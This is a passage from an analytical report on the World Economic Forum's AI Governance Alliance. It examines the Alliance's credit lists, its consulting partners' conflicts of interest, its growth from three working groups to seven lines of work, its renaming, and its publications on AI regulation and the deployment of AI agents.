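The lists look more like membership rolls than a record of who shaped the text. Together they contain 230 different people, and the steering committee had 17 more, at a time when the Forum counted a little over 250 members. Nearly the whole Alliance was therefore thanked for hours of work on drafts, and it is hard to believe that everyone did that work.

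The credits also list no authors. They show who lent staff and whom the Forum counted as a participant, but not who wrote a passage, whose comments the drafters rejected or who approved the final version. They also don't show whether a member read the paper or agreed with it.

The footnotes give better clues, at least about individuals. The Presidio paper names five emerging safeguards that the group might study. Two of them, liquid neural networks and BarrierNets, come from research that Rus co-wrote. The governance paper cites Hendrycks on catastrophic risks and also cites a position paper by Workday, a software company with a member in the group. These members may have suggested their own work, or the drafters may already have known it.

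### The partners' conflict of interest

IBM and Accenture both sell help with the problems the papers describe. In *Why generative AI matters*, a page about its services, Accenture tells companies to establish responsible AI principles and install technology that puts them into practice. IBM sells governance software called watsonx.governance. RTTNews' *IBM Partners With E& To Drive Advanced AI Governance* reports a deal, unveiled at the Forum's 2025 meeting, for IBM to supply this software and consulting to e&, a telecoms company from the United Arab Emirates. Executives of e& had sat in the business and governance groups. The deal may be unrelated to the Alliance, since companies this large have many ways to meet, but it shows the kind of business a partner could hope to gain.

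Consultancies have a reason to present AI governance as complicated, urgent and largely a job for companies, because companies then need advice. The business paper gives the most cause for this concern. It calls an AI ethics council "indispensable for any organization", suggests that small firms may need an external one, and asks for "rigorous self-regulation". IBM had offered something similar through GAIA in 2021. According to its fact sheet on the launch, the company would contribute its approach to AI ethics, its internal governance structure, and consulting expertise for putting AI ethics into practice.

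A more concrete problem is that five of the six success stories in the World Economic Forum's paper feature a company with someone in the working group: Brex, IKEA, Google, PepsiCo with Synthesia, and IBM with NASA. The footnotes for all six cite the companies' own announcements. The credits disclose who these people work for, but a reader would have to compare the table of examples with four pages of names to notice the overlap.

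The objection has decent answers. Nobody hid IBM's role, since the partner's name is on the cover and the fellows' employers are in the credits. The working groups also included IBM's competitors, such as Microsoft and Google in software and EY and Boston Consulting Group in consulting, which had little reason to let through an advertisement for IBM. The Forum's own staff were also formally in charge. In a Forum job advertisement for the quantum technology team, part of the same centre that then ran the Alliance, the duties include coordinating project fellows and taking reports "from concept to delivery". The AI team probably worked similarly.

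Disclosure is the strongest of these answers, although the credits list employers but not what those employers sell. Review by competitors is less reassuring, because rivals would object to praise for an IBM product but would hardly object to advice that leads companies to buy more consulting or software from all of them. People who might have objected, such as trade unionists worried about the clerical jobs, were not in the business group. The advertisement describes the duties of the Forum's staff, but they may still have deferred to seven IBM specialists on technical questions.

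The objection is much weaker for the Presidio paper. Shift-left puts most of the extra work on companies that create models, and IBM is one of them. The governance paper falls in between. Compatible rules would suit Accenture's multinational clients, but simpler compliance might also reduce their need for its advice. The paper acknowledges the criticism that technical standards can move regulatory power from governments to private actors, and its discussion of sandboxes mentions the fear of "regulatory capture through participation."

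## From three working groups to seven lines of work

In November 2026 the Alliance had seven lines of work, up from three working groups in January 2024. The Forum had also replaced one of its two partner firms, added several others and renamed the Alliance. It announced few of these changes, so most of their dates have to be inferred from the wording of its reports.

### The seven lines

The World Economic Forum calls the lines "tracks" or "workstreams" on the Alliance's home page, where it gives their purposes:

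- AI Transformation of Industries: leaders from different industries explore what AI can do for their businesses and what gets in the way.
- Resilient AI Governance and Regulation: policymakers and regulators work on rules and institutions for AI.
- Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities: chief science officers and AI producers develop technical guardrails.
- AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration: participants try to widen access to AI and to improve the infrastructure and data behind it.
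- AI-First Enterprises: this line studies companies built around AI, including the jobs and skills they need.
- AI and Energy: this line covers AI's growing demand for energy and the ways AI could save it.
- MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, and Deployable Solutions): this programme recognizes businesses for AI projects with measurable results.

Organizations apply to MINDS, which is not a working group, and the Forum announces those it chooses as a cohort. According to the World Economic Forum's *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025), MINDS began on 21 January 2025 under the name Frontier MINDS.

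The lines overlap, and the Forum doesn't name them consistently. The World Economic Forum's page for the industries line, *AI Transformation of Industries*, lists both MINDS and the regional line as "cross-cutting topics". In a second list of the seven, on the website of the Centre for AI Excellence, the World Economic Forum uses the name "Frontier AI Systems and Technologies" for the frontier line and "AI and Energy Impact" for the energy line. The industries line has the widest reach of the seven, working with all 22 of the Forum's industry communities and running separate studies of sectors such as banking, telecoms and chemicals.

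### What became of the original groups

The Forum does not seem to have published a guide to which old group became which new line. The table gives the likeliest origins.

| Line in November 2026 | Likely origin | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient AI Governance and Regulation | Resilient Governance and Regulation | Documented |
| Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities | Safe Systems and Technologies | Inferred, with strong evidence |
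| AI Transformation of Industries | Responsible Applications and Transformation, at least in part | Inferred, with weaker evidence |
| AI and Energy | Research within the industries line | Documented, but not the date it became separate |
| AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration | New in 2024 | Documented |
| MINDS | New in January 2025 | Documented |
| AI-First Enterprises | Unknown; first report in June 2026 | Not documented |

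The governance group is easy to trace because the World Economic Forum still uses the old name on a page about the group's work, and credits the group with reports from both 2024 and 2025.

The frontier line is almost certainly the safety group under a new name. The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024), a primer on AI agents, describes the Safe Systems and Technologies group as a meeting place for "chief science officers and AI producers", and the Forum now uses the same phrase for the frontier line. The line's own page, the Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*, lists only one publication, the Forum's May 2026 playbook *AI Agents in Action*. That playbook credits the Safe Systems and Technologies working group for the workshops and interviews behind it.

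Responsible Applications and Transformation is harder to trace, because its name drops out of the Alliance's later reports. Its closest match is AI Transformation of Industries, which also helps companies decide where and how to use AI, but that initiative was more than the old group renamed. In the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Action* (2025), executives of the Forum and Accenture wrote that the Forum had "launched" it within the Alliance and that it had nearly 400 members from over 300 organizations. That was more members than the entire Alliance had a year earlier, so many of them must have been new. Parts of the old group's remit also fit AI-First Enterprises and MINDS, so the Forum may have divided it up.

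Most of the expansion happened in 2024. The industries line existed by 8 October that year, when the World Economic Forum mentioned it in an endnote to a report on regulation. The Forum described energy research as part of that line, and the report's credits include a Forum employee in charge of AI and energy.

The regional line of work also dates from 2024, and its focus has changed since then. KPMG's *From blueprint to reality* (2025) calls it the "Inclusive AI for Growth and Development Initiative" and says that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, began working on it in June 2024. By January 2025 the Forum was calling it AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration. Its first report, the World Economic Forum's *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (2025), still says a lot about inclusion. It sets out nine objectives for countries at any stage of AI development, from sustainable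 infrastructure to ethical guardrails, and promises regional pilot projects. The next two reports, both from 2026, were about "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. The Forum's timeline shows no pilots, though it may not record them.

### The change of name

The AI Governance Alliance became the AI Global Alliance between late November 2025 and late May 2026. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a report on evaluating agents published on 27 November 2025, uses the old name, while the playbook with the same main title, which the Forum dates to 26 May 2026, uses the new one.

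The Forum does not appear to have announced the change or given a reason. One plausible explanation is that most of the Alliance's work was no longer about governance.

The Forum has also applied the new name retroactively. Its timeline wrongly lists the June 2023 launch under the name "AI Global Alliance". The old name still appears elsewhere on the site, for example in the endorsements from Brad Smith and Kent Walker, so readers could easily think there are two organizations.

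### Fourteen publications

The timeline lists 14 publications from October 2024 to June 2026, counting one series of papers as a single item. The table lists partners as given in the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*. Where the Forum doesn't assign a report to a line of work, the table places it under the closest fit.

| Date | Publication | Line | Partner | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
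| Oct 2024 | Governance in the Age of Generative AI | Governance | Accenture | Regulation |
| Dec 2024 | Navigating the AI Frontier | Frontier | Capgemini | Safety |
| Jan 2025 | Industries in the Intelligent Age (series) | Industries | Several | Adoption |
| Jan 2025 | Blueprint for Intelligent Economies | Regional | KPMG | Competitiveness |
| Sep 2025 | Advancing Responsible AI Innovation | Governance | Accenture | Company governance |
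| Nov 2025 | AI Agents in Action: Foundations | Frontier | Capgemini | Safety |
| Dec 2025 | From Paradox to Progress | Energy | Accenture | Energy |
| Jan 2026 | Proof over Promise | MINDS | Accenture | Adoption |
| Jan 2026 | Rethinking AI Sovereignty | Regional | Bain & Company | Competitiveness |
| Mar 2026 | Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI | Industries | Accenture | Adoption |
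| May 2026 | AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty | Regional | Bain & Company | Competitiveness |
| May 2026 | AI Agents in Action: A Playbook | Frontier | Capgemini | Safety |
| Jun 2026 | Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity | Industries | Accenture | Adoption |
| Jun 2026 | The AI-First Operating System | AI-First | Kearney | Adoption |

Five of the 14 publications concern safety or governance, and nine concern adoption, competitiveness or energy. The share on safety or governance fell over time, from both publications in 2024 to two of the five in 2025 and one of the seven in 2026.

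These totals depend on what counts as a publication. The January 2025 series had ten papers at its launch, one of them on cybersecurity. If each paper is counted separately, six of 23 publications are on safety, security or governance. The Forum's list of reports also includes three 2024 papers that are missing from the timeline, on aligning AI with human values, fair use of data and responsible investment. Two of them came from the Forum's Global Future Councils, which are separate expert groups. Adding all three to the original 14 publications gives eight of 17 on those topics, but makes the later decline steeper because the added papers all date from 2024.

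### Advice for governments

The October 2024 report, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, is the governance group's main work on regulation. It has three parts, which the World Economic Forum calls "harness past", "build present" and "plan future".

The first part is the most useful. It recommends that before writing new AI laws, governments check how far their existing laws apply, where those laws conflict, and whether regulators have the capacity to enforce them. The report covers privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition. On copyright, for example, some countries let people copy protected works to analyse them by computer, but it is often unclear whether this exception covers training an AI model. The Forum asks governments to clarify this. It presents the case for paying creators and the developers' case against, but doesn't take a side.

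The second part is about working with companies, academics and civil society, and about governments setting an example in their own use of AI. The third recommends hiring and training people who understand AI, scanning for new risks, rehearsing several possible futures and cooperating with other countries.

The report also returns to the question of who is responsible for a harmful output, which the January 2024 papers had left unresolved. The Forum tells governments to clarify this through legal and regulatory precedents and to fill any gaps they find. This doesn't settle who is responsible when a bank's chatbot harms a customer, but it directs the question to governments, which can settle it.

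### Advice for companies

The governance group's next report, *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (September 2025), was mostly for organizations that use AI. It starts from the problem that 81% of companies are still at an early stage of responsible AI, and offers nine "plays", or sets of practical steps, for turning principles into routine. The World Economic Forum describes the plays as "actionable, scalable and adaptable". Adaptable advice suits a membership that ranges from ministries to software firms, but it is hard to show that a company has failed to follow it.

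The frontier line has focused on AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Its November 2025 report is mainly for organizations adopting them. The World Economic Forum recommends four steps: classify the agent, evaluate how well it performs, assess the risks, and choose safeguards to match.

Classification depends heavily on the difference between autonomy (how far an agent decides for itself what to do) and authority (what it has permission to do). An agent that plans freely but can only read files may be less dangerous than a simple one that can move money. A company can therefore reduce the risk by limiting permissions, even if it can't make the agent more predictable. Although the report is mainly about agents based on language models, its worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which scores medium for autonomy and low for authority.

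For evaluation, the report recommends testing an agent in a sandbox that resembles the real task, then using it under close monitoring, and only then deploying it fully, with human oversight and a fallback. Logs should record what the agent did and why. The Forum warns that public benchmarks miss much of this because they use fixed tasks in tidy conditions. It suggests measures such as success rate, types of error and how well the agent handles unusual cases. But it sets no pass marks, so two companies could run the same tests and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

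In its May 2026 playbook, the World Economic Forum goes further and proposes a written authorization for each deployment, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It records what the agent may do, the controls on it, who is accountable and when the authorization needs renewing. The profile is more usable than anything in the *Presidio AI Framework* because a company can refuse to switch on an agent that lacks one. The company's own risk, compliance and legal staff still give the approval.

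### The partners after January 2024

IBM Consulting, which supported two of the three original groups, is not the named partner on any of the 14 publications. Capgemini, a French consulting and technology company, had replaced it in the safety group by December 2024. The Forum has not publicly explained the switch. *AI safe systems and technologies*, on Capgemini's website, presents the partnership under almost exactly the old group's name. IBM itself stayed involved, with Gary Cohn on the steering committee and an IBM researcher, Kush Varshney, among the 80 people the Forum thanked in the December 2024 primer.

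Accenture stayed with the governance group and took on a lot of work outside it. It is the partner on six of the 13 single reports, across four lines of work, and on five of the ten papers in the January 2025 series. The World Economic Forum credits other papers in that series to Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and PwC. The only academic partner is a cybersecurity centre at Oxford.

Every partner on the single reports is a consulting firm or has a large consulting business. The conflict of interest from January 2024 has therefore spread, because Accenture and Kearney now help write reports on how companies should reorganize around AI, a service both firms sell. Bain's position is more awkward because it is the partner on both sovereignty reports and its chairman, Orit Gadiesh, sits on the steering committee that reviews the Alliance's output. There is no sign that she reviewed either report,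 but the Forum has not published a rule that would stop her from doing so.

*Proof over Promise*, the report on the first MINDS cohort, draws on applicants and interviews to explain how organizations succeed with AI. Companies apply because they think their project went well, so the report can show what successful projects have in common but not whether failed projects did the same things.

### Did the Alliance move away from safety?

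On one reading, the Alliance started with safety and has moved towards promoting AI. Its publications and the Forum's description of its purpose both fit this reading. In 2023 its main aim was to produce recommendations on responsible generative AI. The Forum now says the Alliance "drives the global adoption of AI" that is transparent and accountable, which makes adoption the goal and responsibility a condition on it.

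On the other reading, the Forum added work on adoption and left the rest unchanged. The safety and governance groups both stayed open, and the governance group grew from 85 members in January 2024 to over 110 that October and more than 120 since. Adoption was also important from the start, because the business group was the largest of the original three. Reports are also an incomplete measure of what a group does. The governance group meets regularly, in person and online, and these meetings may influence regulators without producing a document.

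The second reading is more accurate about the groups, but it understates how much the content of their work has changed. According to the timeline, the governance group has not published a major report on regulation since October 2024. In January 2024 the safety group asked the companies that create models to test them and fix problems before release, while its two latest reports are mainly guidance for other companies on how to supervise agents. That safety work is useful and necessary, but the frontier line's remit still includes the developers of advanced AI, and none of the 14 publications is mainly about what those developers should do before they release a model.
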